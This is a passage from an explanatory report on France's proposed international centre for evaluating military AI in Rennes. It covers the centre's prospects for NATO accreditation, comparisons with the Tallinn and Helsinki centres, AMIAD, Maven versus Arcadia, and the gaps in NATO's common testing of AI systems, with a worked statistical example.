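| Expected at the Rennes conference | 22 nations | 19–20 November |
| Declared intention to join | Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden | 20 November |
| Signed commitment | None reported | March 2027 at the earliest |

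The conference directly followed European Cyber Week, an annual event in Rennes, and was held to work out how the centre would operate and who would govern it. dpa-AFX reported on onvista that the ministry announced the four declarations on the evening of 20 November and that the five countries plan to found the centre together. The Express Tribune reported in its headline that four countries were joining France. The ministry itself said only that the four had announced "their intention to join". France chose the site, subject and timetable before any of them declared that intention, but they can still shape the founding texts.

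The four countries' declarations still go further than the interest that six countries had expressed a week earlier. If the four were among those six, the other two made no declaration. Neither did most of the 22 nations expected at the conference, though many may have come only to listen.

Germany and Italy are on both the October and November lists, and Poland and Sweden were added in November. The United Kingdom is only on the October list. This does not mean it has refused to join, since backing a NATO centre never committed it to paying for one or sending staff.

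All five countries now involved belong to both NATO and the European Union. This may be a coincidence, since the ministry says the centre remains open to other "like-minded nations". That description could include Britain, Norway or Canada. It does not require NATO membership, so in principle France could also invite Ukraine, which has more recent experience of AI in combat than any of the five.

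### What the members still have to agree

According to the ministry, France and the participating nations will next draft the founding texts. The countries should then formalise their commitments at a meeting in March 2027. It is unclear whether they will sign a full agreement there or something shorter, such as a joint declaration with the details to follow.

Money is one open question. Reuters reported in November that neither the funding nor the membership was final, as EconoTimes relayed. The partners have to decide whether each pays an equal share or whether France, as host, pays more. They also have to settle

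- who appoints the director, and whether the post always goes to a French officer or official;
- whether each member has one vote, and which decisions need unanimity;
- who may join later, and whether countries outside NATO can vote;
- what test data and operational experience members must share, and who may see it.

The last point is probably the hardest. A common evaluation method is much more useful if members can try it on real systems and data, but an enemy who obtained the results could use them to defeat those systems. The companies that sell the systems will also object to sharing results with their competitors' governments. If members share only harmless information, the centre may produce only the kind of general guidance that many institutions already publish.

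The timetable is tight. Reuters reported that the centre is due to open in summer 2027, and the ministry wants "full operational capability" the same year. In Toulouse, 14 months passed between the first founding conference and the signing of the memorandum, and the centre declared full capability three years after that. Rennes has about four months for the first stage and at most nine for the second. France also holds a presidential election in the spring, between the March meeting and the opening.

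ICAID has fewer countries to satisfy so far than the Space centre in Toulouse did, and it does not have to wait for NATO. A summer opening with a French core and a few foreign officers therefore looks feasible. Full capability by December is harder to believe, unless the ministry means something more modest by that than the Space centre did.

### What accreditation would add

The most valuable thing NATO could give ICAID is a recognised role as the alliance's main adviser on military AI. Without that role, the centre's evaluation methods would be one proposal among several. The members could still adopt them for their own forces and write them into contracts without anyone else's consent. If five countries with large defence budgets asked for the same tests, suppliers would have a strong reason to adopt them. The members could also propose the methods as a NATO standard, since they all take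 part in the alliance's standardisation work. Other allies could object, as they could to a proposal from an accredited centre.

ICAID would also lack a regular place in the annual system through which NATO headquarters request work from the centres. Headquarters could still approach it informally, and even accredited centres can turn requests down. The greater loss would be routine contact with NATO, which helps a centre's staff learn what commanders need and makes commanders more likely to use its work.

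The third possible benefit is legal status under the Paris Protocol. A separate 1951 agreement already covers the forces of one NATO member stationed in another, so German or Polish officers in Rennes would have some legal protection. But that agreement does not make the centre an international body. France and its partners would need their own treaty or a French law to do that.

Independence from NATO also has advantages. An accredited centre must open its activities to all 32 members, while ICAID can limit sensitive work to countries that trust one another with the data. It can also give a vote to a country outside the alliance, which NATO's rules do not allow. However, France still wants accreditation eventually, so if ICAID's members use this freedom fully in the founding texts, they may have to rewrite them later. Following NATO's model from the start would make accreditation easier,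 but ICAID would accept many of the constraints before it had any of the benefits.

### The precedents in Tallinn and Helsinki

Estonia's cyber defence centre shows that a centre can exist before NATO accredits it. Seven countries (Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Spain) signed its founding memorandum in May 2008. The North Atlantic Council accredited it and gave it international status that October. The United States joined in 2011, and Britain and France joined later.

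A centre can therefore succeed even if its small founding group leaves out major allies. But the Tallinn centre was unaccredited for only five months and had prepared for accreditation from the beginning. Estonia proposed it in 2004, and Allied Command Transformation approved the concept in 2006. ICAID has no publicly known approval of this kind, and the pause on new centres has no end date. The Estonian case suggests that more allies may join the Rennes centre later if it proves useful, but it is weaker evidence that NATO will accredit the centre quickly.

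The Tallinn centre's best-known publication, the 2013 *Tallinn Manual* on how international law applies to cyber warfare, did not depend on NATO's authority either. Independent experts wrote it at the centre's invitation, and it expressly does not represent NATO's position, yet governments and lawyers around the world consult it. A good manual on testing military AI could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to make useful because engineers would have to be able to apply it to systems that change every few months.

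The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, in Helsinki, currently resembles ICAID more closely. Despite its name, it is not a NATO-accredited centre. It deals with hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, disinformation and pressure on elections. Nine countries, including France, Germany, Poland and Sweden, signed its founding memorandum in April 2017, and it opened that autumn. Finland gave it legal personality by national law. Membership is open to all EU and NATO countries, and more than thirty have joined.

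The Helsinki centre has operated without accreditation for nine years and still works closely with NATO. It runs exercises and training, publishes research, and brings together officials from both organisations. Its quick start also makes the plan for Rennes to secure commitments in March and open in the summer seem more realistic.

The Helsinki centre is an imperfect model for two reasons. First, NATO and the EU had both endorsed the project before it began, and NATO's secretary general attended the opening, so the centre had the alliance's political support without its accreditation. NATO has given ICAID no comparable public endorsement. Second, the centres do different work. Officials can learn a good deal about disinformation from published research and exercises, but evaluating military AI requires access to systems and data that governments and companies guard closely.

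The Helsinki centre's size has also protected it. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the centre, along with dozens of other international organisations, but more than thirty members remained to share the work and costs. If ICAID opened with five members and one of France's four partners left, it could lose about a quarter of its foreign staff.

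## Why does France want to host the centre, and why in Rennes?

France is to fill half the posts in the centre, which will build nothing for French forces. The defence ministry presents this mainly as cooperation between allies. French ministers and generals have been more open about their aims for military AI in general. They want France to depend less on American technology, and they hope other European countries will adopt a French alternative. Common test methods could help with both aims. The choice of Rennes is easier to explain, because AMIAD, the agency setting up the centre, has its headquarters just outside the city.

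### AMIAD's work for the French forces

The defence ministry created AMIAD on 1 May 2024 as the first concrete step in the AI strategy it had announced in March. The agency reports directly to the minister and supervises all the ministry's AI projects. Its main task is to turn experiments into tools the forces can use, according to AASSDN's *Innovation* (2026), a ministry text on the website of an association of former French intelligence staff. AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, began his career at the defence procurement agency (DGA) and helped prepare France's 2018 national AI strategy. He then held management posts at Google Research and Google Brain.

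AMIAD grew quickly because it took on staff the ministry already employed. Rondepierre told members of parliament that, from September 2024, about fifty experts joined from existing teams, and that the agency had 105 staff on 1 January 2025 (Theatrum Belli, *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)*, 2025). The ministry planned to recruit 300 people by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published a current headcount.

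The budget is harder to establish. *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, says that France's military spending law for 2024–2030 sets aside US$150 million for defence AI, and that the government plans to double this to US$2.3 billion. The second figure is far more than double the first, so they must measure different things, perhaps an annual amount and a total for the whole period. Both cover defence AI as a whole, and AMIAD's share does not appear to be public.

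The agency has two main sites. Its management and engineers work on a DGA site in Bruz, south of Rennes. Its researchers are in Palaiseau, south of Paris, on the campus of the École polytechnique, an engineering school under the defence ministry. The research hub opened in March 2025 to work with civilian scientists, attract young specialists and contribute to leading international publications, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025). In February 2026, AMIAD agreed to set up a joint robotics and drone laboratory with ENSTA, another engineering school, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées* (2026).

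AMIAD divides its work into three fields:

- AI inside weapons, sensors and robots
- AI for operations, such as image analysis, intelligence, cybersecurity and decision support
- AI for administration, including personnel, health care and finance

The most ambitious project is Pendragon, a combat unit of autonomous robots planned for 2027. A more modest one, the ministry's GenIAI platform, translates and summarises documents on its secure internal network. It has reached more than 100,000 users, according to RSIS. Since September 2025 the ministry has had a classified supercomputer, Asgard, in Suresnes, near Paris. But French senators consider this progress insufficient, according to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*.

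Pendragon illustrates how AMIAD and ICAID would differ. AMIAD has to make the robots work and deliver them to a French unit. ICAID could study what an allied commander would need to know before letting such robots operate beside their own troops, including who can stop them. ICAID would also be much smaller and would answer to several governments with different equipment and rules, whereas AMIAD answers to one minister.

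### What Rennes already has

The DGA site in Bruz is one of the best arguments for Rennes. Its engineers work on cyber-defence, measure the performance of missile seekers (the devices that guide a missile to its target) and run an expert centre for electronic warfare. Journalists were due to see all three when Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, visited in June 2026, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants*. On the visit, she opened a new building for AMIAD.

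The work on missile seekers may be more relevant to ICAID than the better-known work on cyber-defence. A seeker has to pick out a target while an enemy tries to deceive it, and the engineers who test it have to decide which conditions to try and how many failures are acceptable. The same questions arise in testing many AI systems.

Defence24 describes Rennes as home to one of France's most important cyber-defence ecosystems. The armed forces' cyber command has units there, and the army trains its signals specialists in neighbouring Cesson-Sévigné. Inria, the national institute for computer science, has a research centre in the city, and companies including Thales, Airbus and Orange have cybersecurity teams in the area. In 2014 the defence ministry and the Brittany region founded a cyber cluster to connect the military, researchers and industry.

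These groups meet every November at European Cyber Week. AMIAD holds its Conference on Artificial Intelligence for Defence at the event, so specialists from allied countries already have a reason to come to Rennes.

Cyber-defence and AI evaluation are different fields, though, and some of AMIAD's most useful resources, its research hub and the Asgard supercomputer, are near Paris, about an hour and a half away by train. Foreign staff could probably not use Asgard, because the ministry reserves it for its most sensitive data. Rennes offers them proximity to people who build and test military systems, and it gives the centre a local job market from which to recruit.

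### Control over dependence

AMIAD's purpose is to let France master defence AI without depending on others, according to ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI*. The chief of the French defence staff made a similar argument in October 2026, saying that control of data will be central to sovereignty and that France cannot leave it to either China or the United States (Boursorama, *IA de défense*, 2026).

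On 19 June 2026, at the opening in Bruz, Vautrin declared defence AI an "essential security interest" of France. European law allows governments to depart from ordinary purchasing procedures to protect such interests. Vautrin said this would help start-ups win contracts and, where necessary, cut delays from months to weeks. The decision covers AI in systems that make it possible to use or suppress force, according to the ministry statement in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

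According to the same statement, the ministry must control the dependencies it consents to, so it accepts that it will have some but wants to choose them. The French operate Asgard themselves, for example, but an American company, Hewlett-Packard, designed it, and it runs on chips from another, Nvidia. RSIS calls this approach "bounded sovereignty" and considers complete technological independence unlikely, because France lacks the necessary capital markets, advanced chip production and computing infrastructure.

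An evaluation centre fits this policy well. A government that can test a foreign system thoroughly takes less risk in buying it and can compare it with a domestic product on the same terms.

But the June decision also creates a difficulty for ICAID. Vautrin said it puts AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. States share very little in those fields, even with close allies. France may therefore find it hard to open AMIAD's work to its partners, and they will probably share no more of their own work than France does.

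### The agreement with Mistral

The ministry's main supplier of language models is Mistral AI, a Paris company. On 8 January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed forces and its other departments access to Mistral's models, software and services, as Marchandon reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Public bodies linked to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, can also use them. AMIAD oversees the agreement.

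Mistral said it would train the models further on defence data, and they are to run on France's own infrastructure. If a model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may be able to read officers' queries and can cut off access. A foreign government with authority over the supplier could order it to do either. Running the model on the ministry's own machines lets French staff control who sees the data, and the software keeps working even if relations with the supplier break down.

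The agreement builds on a March 2025 accord that covered finished products for the forces and joint research on robotics, automation and models small enough to run inside equipment. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) lists uses that range from drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions to controlling the Pendragon robots. The risks differ greatly, because a lawyer can correct a badly drafted contract before anyone signs it, while there may be no time to check a robot's actions in combat.

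### Maven, NATO's American system

NATO has chosen an American product, the Maven Smart System from the data company Palantir, for one of the most sensitive uses of AI. The system combines large amounts of battlefield data and uses AI to help commanders identify targets and make decisions faster. It comes from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect and track objects in drone and surveillance data. NATO staff began training on the system in August 2025, and it was the alliance's first AI-enabled software for command and control, according to *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026).

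By June 2026 Maven was working with more than ten other NATO systems. US Army Colonel Arnel David, who leads the Maven task force at NATO's operational headquarters, told Ruitenberg that the system was about to reach full operational capability.

General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, said that NATO's use of Maven raised questions of digital sovereignty, and asked whether allies should "adopt Maven blindly". He also said that Maven had not integrated the requirements of Federated Mission Networking, the NATO standards that let members' command networks exchange information, and that several countries besides France had raised questions about working with Maven.

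Palantir replied that Maven complied with the principles of the standards and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. A spokesman for the operational headquarters said that the system was compatible and that countries were free to choose their own. These statements can be reconciled, because a system can follow the principles of a standard before it has passed all the checks. Maven therefore still had checks to pass in June, but Justel's description probably made the gap sound larger than it was.

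### Arcadia, the French alternative

Arcadia is France's alternative to Maven and is meant to do much the same job. The army, the general staff and the ministry's digital commission have developed it with French and European companies, including Mistral, Thales, Airbus and Safran's AI subsidiary.

Arcadia and Maven differ mainly in where they store data and do their computing. Arcadia links command posts to servers in the field through a mesh network, in which each point can connect to several others. Maven's architecture is more centralised (Rommen, 2026, *NATO drills*). French officials say Arcadia's design lets units keep working when an enemy disrupts part of the network. That is plausible, but servers that lose contact with one another can end up with different pictures of the battle, which somebody then has to reconcile.

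France tried Arcadia in two exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France. It then planned to take the system to NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026, where countries test whether their systems can exchange information. No results appear to be public. Justel described Arcadia as designed to meet the NATO standards, which does not mean it has been certified as meeting them. The exercise would test Arcadia's connections more than the quality of its AI, since a system can send a target's position correctly even if it has identified the wrong vehicle.

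Arcadia is also well behind Maven. General Benoît Desmeulles, commander of the French 1st Army Corps, said in April that a sovereign equivalent of Maven could be available within a few months and ready for exercises in September 2027, according to C4ISRNET's *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven* (2026). He presumably meant Arcadia. The ministry presented Arcadia to journalists on 29 September, but Lausson (2026) reports in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* that it will not enter service before the end of 2027. By then NATO will have had Maven for more than two years, and its staff will have built habits and procedures around it.

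France still has reason to expect some demand. Justel said European partners had told him they adopted Maven because they had no choice and would take a European system if one existed. He was promoting the alternative, so his account needs support from other sources, and Rommen provides some support. The Dutch state secretary for defence, Derk Boswijk, told parliament that a full alternative to Palantir must be available within two years, and Denmark was reportedly looking for a local replacement.

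Germany has ruled out American companies for the contracts in question, according to Rommen. Thomas Daum, its head of cyber defence, explained that he could not let industry staff into the national database. This is of limited help to France, because the same objection would apply to a French company.

### What France would gain as host

Defence24 argues that hosting the centre would give France influence over how NATO thinks about AI in command, intelligence and targeting. Much of this influence would come from ordinary staff work, where the host has the most people. When the centre drafted a doctrine text or test standard, other countries would usually amend the draft rather than write their own. Officers who attended its courses would take its terms and methods home. The French-led Space centre in Toulouse already influences NATO's space doctrine in this way.

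RSIS sees the same opportunity for France on a larger scale. France cannot match the United States or China in technology, but it can shape standards and offer itself as another supplier of military AI.

NATO has few institutions in France, and Frédéric Pesme notes that they are all small. His 2025 paper for the French Institute of International Relations, *Comprendre l'écosystème d'acquisition de l'OTAN*, lists a support office for NATO's science organisation in Neuilly-sur-Seine, the programme office for a fuel pipeline network in Versailles, and the two Centres of Excellence. The alliance has around twenty military headquarters in Europe and the United States. None of them is in France, even though France paid 10.19% of NATO's common budgets in 2025.

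France wants to host the centre largely for historical reasons. President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's integrated command in 1966, and the alliance moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels the following year. France returned to the command structure only in 2009, when other countries had long been hosting the main headquarters. It has had influence since then, because a French officer has always led Allied Command Transformation. But a Centre of Excellence is one of the few NATO institutions that a country can offer on its own initiative and at its own expense. Without accreditation, ICAID does not add to France's share of NATO institutions, which may be one reason why France is still seeking it.

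### Could the centre favour French industry?

A host that gains influence over standards can use it to help its own companies. No government or company appears to have publicly accused the Rennes centre of serving this purpose. Karolina Grenda, who designed the rival Polish proposal, publicly listed early influence over standards as one advantage for Poland of hosting the centre, and the same reasoning applies to France.

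French companies have a great deal to gain. Arcadia is worth billions of euros, and Thales plans to bid for every layer of it, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions from France's anti-Palantir* (2026). In the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, an amendment to the military spending law would favour French and other EU suppliers of AI for command and require the government to report every year on the deployment of French systems among allied forces. It is not clear whether the amendment passed.

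La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that France failed to obtain EU funding for Arcadia because Brussels considered the project too French for the time being. The successful bids each involved about ten companies from several countries. ICAID could help France find the partners that Arcadia lacked by bringing officers from Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden into regular contact with the French engineers. There is no evidence that France is setting up the centre for this purpose, and the bid for a NATO centre was under way well before the setback in Brussels.

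Bias in a test method could be hard to recognise. Suppose the centre proposes a common test for command software. If the test gives most weight to how the software performs after an enemy has cut half its connections, Arcadia should do well, provided French officials are right about its design. Maven would probably win a test based mainly on how many NATO systems already work with the software. Officers could defend either choice on military grounds, so the French staff could prefer the first in good faith.

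The best protection against this is that the members of such centres share control. If ICAID follows NATO's model, each member will have a vote on its programme of work. Half of the staff are due to come from other countries. The partners also have their own companies to protect, such as Leonardo in Italy and Saab in Sweden, so they would have good reason to reject a method that suited only Thales. The French forces themselves want competition for Arcadia, according to La Lettre, and the Danish company Systematic is one of Thales's rivals.

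Shared control would work less well against a bias towards European suppliers in general. All five countries now involved could benefit from a method that made Maven look worse than it is, so none would have a strong interest in objecting. American or British participation would help, if either country wanted to join. The founding texts could also require the centre to publish its test methods wherever secrecy allows, so that Palantir and the governments that use its software could challenge them.

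## What does NATO lack in military AI that such a centre could supply?

NATO allies have agreed on principles for AI, and at least eight NATO bodies work on some aspect of it. But the allies seem to lack a common method for testing military AI systems, which would let one country rely on another's results, and a permanent staff to keep that method up to date. A small centre in Rennes could supply both. It could do much less about Europe's dependence on American models, which worries European analysts at least as much.

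### Six principles

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, the allies committed themselves to six principles for the AI applications they develop or consider using:

- Lawfulness: the application complies with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law.
- Responsibility and accountability: people use judgement and care, and a human being answers for what the system does.
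- Explainability and traceability: users and reviewers can understand the application well enough for its purpose and can trace the data and procedures behind it.
- Reliability: the application has a clearly defined use, and its owners test its safety, security and robustness in that use for as long as it is in service.
- Governability: people can notice when the system behaves in unintended ways and can switch it off.
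- Bias mitigation: developers and users take steps to reduce unintended bias in the application and its data.

NATO describes its AI principles as a baseline for all types of AI. It expected more detailed practices to follow and hoped the principles would help the allies' forces work together. They can help only to a limited extent, because the reliability principle requires testing but doesn't specify which tests are good enough for which purposes.

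### The unfinished testing system

The allies revised NATO's AI strategy in July 2024. By then generative AI, which produces text, computer code and realistic images, had become widely available, and NATO considered it vital to start using such technology as soon as possible. The revised strategy also includes a plan for an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

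The four terms overlap, but verification shows whether a system meets its specification, while validation shows whether it works in its intended use. Suppose a contract requires a program to find vehicles in daylight photographs. A program that does this passes verification, but it could still fail validation if the unit that receives it flies mostly at night.

Some of the testing sites the strategy relies on are centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's start-up accelerator. NATO enlarged this network to 182 centres in 28 countries in March 2024. The centres cover many technologies besides AI and mainly help young companies try out their products. Allies therefore have plenty of laboratories and test ranges, but these do not by themselves produce comparable results.

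NATO has been slower to set common rules. It began work on a certification standard for AI on 7 February 2023, according to a NATO Library list of news items, and said then that the standard should be ready by the end of that year. As of early December 2026, neither a finished standard in general use nor a working alliance-wide testing system appears to be public. Karolina Grenda, the main advocate of the Polish centre, told Olech last summer that no single institution was responsible for building the system.

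Grenda had an interest in finding a gap, and some of the work may be classified. But companies have to know which tests their products must pass, so if a testing system were in regular use, there would probably be public evidence of it. Most likely, individual countries and NATO bodies have parts of such a system, but nobody has joined them together yet.

### Which NATO bodies already work on AI

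| Body | Its part in AI |
|---|---|
| Allied Command Transformation | Tries out AI for military decisions and training, and organises interoperability trials |
| NATO Communications and Information Agency | Buys and runs information technology for NATO's headquarters |
| Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board | Helps allies put the six principles into practice |
| Science and Technology Organization | Brings national researchers together for joint studies |
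| DIANA | Supports start-ups and gives them access to test centres |
| Command and control centre, Utrecht | AI as an aid to commanders |
| Cyber defence centre, Tallinn | AI in cyber attack and defence |
| Strategic communications centre, Riga | AI in propaganda and other attempts to influence opinion |

Allied Command Transformation mainly wants NATO to adopt AI faster. When the Military Committee visited the command's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, in March 2026, the command presented AI tools that could speed up analysis and decisions, and others that could reduce the staff work needed to design an exercise. It also warned of the risks of delay (Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). The command's interoperability exercises test whether systems can exchange information, but not how good the AI is.

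The communications agency bought the Maven Smart System for NATO's operational headquarters in 2025, and it has to make such products work with the rest of the alliance's networks. It can test what it buys, but the allies buy most of their forces' equipment themselves.

The Review Board comes closest to what France has in mind for Rennes. NATO set it up as a forum for the allies and as the focal point of its efforts to govern the responsible development and use of AI (NATO, 2022). The certification standard is the Board's project. The Board is made up of national representatives and has no laboratory of its own. Its members can agree that a supplier must test an image-recognition program for bias, but somebody else has to decide how many images the test needs, who labels them and how large an error is acceptable.

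The science organisation has people who could answer those questions, but its research groups usually disband after about three years, and their members have other jobs in national laboratories and universities. This arrangement suits a study with a clear end better than a test method, which somebody has to revise whenever the technology changes.

The centres in Utrecht, Tallinn and Riga each deal with AI as it affects their own subject, which is sensible because a specialist in cyber defence will understand an AI-assisted attack better than a generalist. But image-recognition programs for drones and programs that predict when a lorry will need repairs fall outside all three subjects.

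### Four gaps, of different sizes

Grenda told Olech that a NATO centre for AI would fill gaps in doctrine, testing and certification, the collection of combat experience, and control over the models the alliance uses. The case for a new body is much stronger for some of these gaps than for others.

NATO's clearest gap is in testing and certification. Several bodies work on parts of the problem, but none has the permanent technical staff to write and maintain methods for all kinds of military AI. A centre could do this for the Review Board, which would keep the authority to interpret the principles. If the centre also interpreted them, governments could fairly object that it duplicated the board.

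NATO is only partly equipped to learn from the use of AI in combat. It has a lessons-learned centre in Lisbon, and it analyses the war in Ukraine with Ukrainian officers in Bydgoszcz, but neither specialises in AI. AI failures are easy to misreport. "The drone missed the target" could mean that the model failed to recognise it, that the enemy jammed the link, or that the operator trusted a poor suggestion. To learn from such a report, an analyst would need to know the software version, the weather, what the model displayed and what the operator did next. A specialised centre could design a common form for recording these details and persuade its members to use it.

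It is less obvious that NATO needs separate AI doctrine. Grenda is right that NATO has no coherent set of texts on the military use of AI. But a pilot will look for guidance on AI in the doctrine for air operations, and a logistics officer in the doctrine for logistics. A centre may only need to help the people who write those doctrines.

The fourth gap, control over models, is real, but no Centre of Excellence could fill it.

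### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a model that finds military vehicles in drone images. One country tests it on summer images containing 100 vehicles, and the model finds 95. A partner country tests it on winter images, also containing 100 vehicles, and the model finds 70.

Even a careful test on 100 vehicles leaves some uncertainty, because a different 100 would have given a slightly different result. The 95% interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests, runs from about 89% to 98% for the summer images and from about 60% to 78% for the winter ones. These ranges do not come close to overlapping, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. The best estimate of the gap is 25 percentage points, but anything from about 15 to 35 is compatible with the two tests.

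Snow may make the model less accurate, but the tests do not establish this. The partner may also have flown higher, used an older camera, or photographed vehicles under camouflage nets. It may have counted a vehicle as found only if the model outlined it accurately, while the first country accepted a rough mark nearby. Although both countries did honest work, an officer with both reports cannot tell how the model would perform on a winter operation with cameras as good as those used in the summer test.

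If the first country passes on only its own figure, the partner's officers might expect to miss one vehicle in twenty but actually miss six.

### What a common method would have to fix

The countries would first need to agree on which vehicles to include in the test data, how many should be partly hidden, and who checks the labels. They would also have to keep the test images away from the supplier, because a model trained on those images can score well without being able to recognise vehicles in new ones. Testing on more vehicles would narrow the interval, to about 93% to 96% if the model found 950 of 1,000. But a thousand vehicles in ten photographs of the same convoy are much weaker evidence than a thousand from different places, since whatever confuses the model in one picture probably affects every vehicle in it.

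Conditions are harder, because nobody can test them all. A method could prescribe a minimum set, such as summer and winter, day and night, and clear sky and fog, and require separate results for each. A combined summer and winter result of 165 vehicles found out of 200, or 82.5%, would hide the difference between the seasons. The method should also record the software version, since an update can improve one result and worsen another.

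Tests should also include the people and other systems that work with the model. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation rather than creating new kinds of vulnerability. If so, testing the model alone misses part of the danger. In a fuller test, officers would use the model under time pressure, and evaluators would count how often they accepted a wrong suggestion. Ukraine's experience also supports testing whole systems. *NATO’s digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that commentators credit particular drones with Ukraine's progress in 2026 and underestimate Delta, the command system that combines the country's battlefield data.

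Results also depend on the measure used. The 95% figure is the share of real vehicles that the model found, and it doesn't count false alarms. Suppose that in the summer test the model also marked 40 tractors, sheds and rocks as military vehicles. Then 95 of its 135 alarms were correct, or about 70%. One country could truthfully advertise the model as 95% accurate and another as 70%, using the same test. Most models also have an adjustable threshold. Lowering it finds more vehicles but produces more false alarms, so countries that compare results need to use the same setting or report several.

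Governments could measure models in the same way and still set their own pass marks. A model that finds 70% of vehicles may be useful to an analyst who will look at every image anyway, but it would be a poor choice for deciding that a road is clear. Leaving the pass marks to each government should make the common method easier to agree on.

Finally, the countries would have to decide who may see what, because the results could help an enemy. Each country could test on its own secret images, using the common method, and share only the results with the partners who will rely on the system. Those partners would have to trust that it had followed the method. Occasional visits by evaluators from another member could help, and a small international staff would be well suited to organising them.

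### Why Europeans may need their own tests

The allies' agreement on principles has become less secure since 2021. *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence* (Eglit, Jermalavičius and Põder, 24 November 2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Tallinn, argues that the alliance's unity on these principles depended on American leadership. European governments assumed that the United States would stay within the consensus and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from it would continue to comply with the principles.

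Eglit and her co-authors think this assumption no longer holds. In their view, competition with China has led the second Trump administration to set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. They cite a presidential memorandum that calls for the armed forces to adopt the most advanced AI faster, and a new Pentagon AI strategy with similar aims. As they see it, Washington increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans care more about integrating AI safely, transparently and accountably.

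This contrast is somewhat oversimplified. NATO's 2024 strategy also emphasises speed, and an American programme can move quickly and still test thoroughly. But a European buyer who once took compliance for granted now has a reason to check it, and needs a good test and sufficient access to the product to do so.

The brief's other main concern is that European allies have adopted military AI unevenly and depend on the United States for advanced models. It recommends that they speed up the coherent and safe deployment of military AI and do more, nationally and together, to build an entire European AI ecosystem. The goal is for Europe to be able to use AI to coordinate operations across all domains of warfare, even without American help.

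The Rennes centre fits the first recommendation well. Adoption is uneven partly because some countries lack knowledge, and a country with few specialists could save years by using methods that France or Germany had already tried. Common methods could also bring NATO and the European Union closer together, since both are developing rules and tests for defence AI. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* identifies the greatest risk as these efforts diverging with no one managing the process. The five countries involved in Rennes belong to both organisations, so they have little reason to want two sets of tests.

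The centre can do little about the second recommendation. *European Defence AI* (2026), published by Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, uses three criteria to judge whether cooperation reduces dependence on American suppliers: control over access, the ability to maintain and adapt the systems, and credible alternatives. An evaluation centre does not give its members control over access to a supplier's software or the ability to adapt it. It could help with the third criterion by showing whether a European product is good enough to replace an American one.

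### The British-German route

Governments can also cooperate on military AI in pairs. On 2 November 2026, ten days before France presented its centre, the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and his British counterpart, Wes Streeting, announced in Berlin that their countries would work together on military AI. *Germany and UK expand defence cooperation* (2026), on a German public information site, lists this alongside a precision weapon with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, joint purchases of Eurofighter missiles and a new space project.

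Germany and the UK signed the Trinity House Agreement in October 2024 to bring their armed forces and defence industries closer together. A year later they added Cyber Lighthouse, a project to align their cyber forces, develop secure cloud networks and share information with NATO allies. Their ministers have now extended it to joint research, testing and use of AI, according to China Military Online's *Germany, UK accelerate defense cooperation in emerging domains* (2026).

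Streeting had described the plan in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* before the meeting. He expected officials and companies from both countries to hold talks early in 2027, according to Gao's *英德两国拟将人工智能纳入军事合作* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Euronews' *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI in 2027* (2026) puts the talks in the spring and adds that neither government has named any systems or budgets. So far the plan is a joint statement of intent, about as far from a working programme as the centre in Rennes.

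Britain and Germany want to develop AI together, which ICAID will not do, and they have included companies from the start. Two governments can also agree on a budget, a supplier and rules for secret data more easily than five can. But the results would belong to those two countries. If Poland or Sweden wanted to use a British-German system, it would have to rely on tests it had no part in designing.

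Testing may be difficult even for two countries. Jia Zhenzhen and Zheng Siqing, who wrote the article for China Military Online, point out that Britain and Germany still have to work out how to share classified data across different systems, and that it is uncertain whether they can establish common testing standards. Both work at a university of the Chinese armed forces, so they are hardly neutral observers of European defence. But their assessment is reasonable on this point, and France wants its centre to work on the problem they describe.

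Britain has made other agreements of this kind. In August 2026 it signed an AI partnership with Ukraine that gives it access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs (Prime Minister's Office, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, 2026). On 12 November, the day of the French presentation, it published a joint statement with Norway on AI that includes defence (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain may prefer bilateral deals, which would help explain why it has not said it will join ICAID, but nothing in these agreements prevents it from doing both, as Germany intends to.

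Germany could therefore connect the two projects. If German engineers used the Rennes methods to test what they developed with Britain, the British would become familiar with those methods without joining the centre. If the engineers used separate British-German methods, Europe would have another set of results to reconcile.

### What 34 people can do

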